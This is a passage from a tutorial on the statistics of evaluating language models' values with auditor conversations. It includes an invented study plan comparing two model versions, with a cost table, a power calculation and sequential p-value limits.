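At these prices, single-turn versions are worth buying only if the correlation is above about 0.47. The threshold is higher if a model writes each extra scenario at a cost of 2 cents. It falls below 0.1 if a person reads and scores every conversation, at about $24 each. This helps explain why the method is popular for reducing the need for human ratings, and why it may help less when models do all the work.

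Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a refinement in which researchers run conversations more often where the questionnaire score is likely to be wrong. Each conversation is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the Greek school survey. Every scenario must keep some chance of selection, or the estimate could be biased. Researchers also need pilot data to learn where the questionnaire score fails.

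### A worked study plan

In this invented plan, a developer wants to know whether an updated model protects absent people as well as the previous version did. The main outcome is the average difference between the two versions on the 1-to-10 universalism rubric. The smallest difference that matters is half a point, and the budget is $500. One auditor holds all the conversations, and three judges take turns across scenarios. The same judge scores both versions on a given scenario, so most of the effect of that judge's strictness cancels out of the difference.

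1. Both versions answer the Portrait Values Questionnaire in 20 wordings. The researcher reports these results separately, as self-descriptions.
2. In the pilot, each version has two conversations and one single-turn exchange in each of 30 scenarios. Somebody reads ten of the transcripts and corrects any faulty instructions.
3. The researcher uses the pilot to set the sample size and decide whether to keep the single-turn versions, then writes down the rules for the main study.
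4. Each version has one conversation in each of 68 new scenarios. The study stops if the paired difference has a p-value below 0.01.
5. Otherwise, the researcher runs another 68 scenarios and tests all 136 together, this time requiring a p-value below 0.04.

After each main conversation, the target also answers the six universalism items, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Comparing these answers with its answers to the same wording in fresh prompts shows whether the argument changed how it describes itself.

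| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | $1 |
| Writing 166 scenarios | $3 |
| Pilot conversations (120) | $58 |
| Pilot single-turn versions (60) | $2 |
| Reading ten transcripts | $240 |
| First half of the main study (136 conversations) | $65 |
| Second half (136 conversations) | $65 |
| Universalism items after the main conversations | $5 |
| Reserve for failed conversations | $61 |

Suppose we estimate from the pilot that the true difference between the versions has a variance of 1 across scenarios, and that each version's conversations add a variance of 1.5. With one conversation per version, the variance of the paired difference is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. For 80% power at the final test, the study needs (2.05 + 0.84)² × 4 / 0.5² ≈ 134 scenarios, rounded up to 136 in the plan. Under the allocation formula, adding scenarios is better than repeating conversations here, because a model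 writes new scenarios for 2 cents each.

Only a quarter of that variance lies between scenarios, so the single-turn differences can't correlate with the conversation differences at more than 0.5. The correlation in the pilot is 0.3, below the 0.47 the plan requires, so the researcher drops the single-turn versions and spends the money on conversations. A correlation from 30 scenarios is imprecise, but both estimates are unbiased, so a wrong decision would only waste some money.

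The p-value limits are below the usual 0.05 because each extra test of the data adds a chance of a false positive. Testing at 5% both halfway and at the end would produce a false positive in about 8% of studies, and five evenly spaced tests would produce one in about 14%. Limits of 1% and 4% keep the total to at most 5%. A rule that stops only when the money runs out, like the one in Angelopoulos and colleagues' method, needs no correction because it doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

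If the true difference is half a point, this study has about a 30% chance of stopping halfway, which would save $65. It can stop there only if the observed difference is at least 0.62 points, so a result from stopping early overstates a true difference of half a point. The researcher therefore has to report that the study stopped early.

If the study runs to the end, the margin of error will be about 0.34 points. An observed difference of 0.1 would give an interval from −0.24 to 0.44, which rules out the half-point difference the developer cares about. The margin could be wider, because with 30 pilot scenarios the true variance may be up to 1.8 times the estimate. In that case the researcher reports the wider interval. Adding scenarios because a p-value of 0.06 looks promising would mean running a third test, which the plan didn't allow for.
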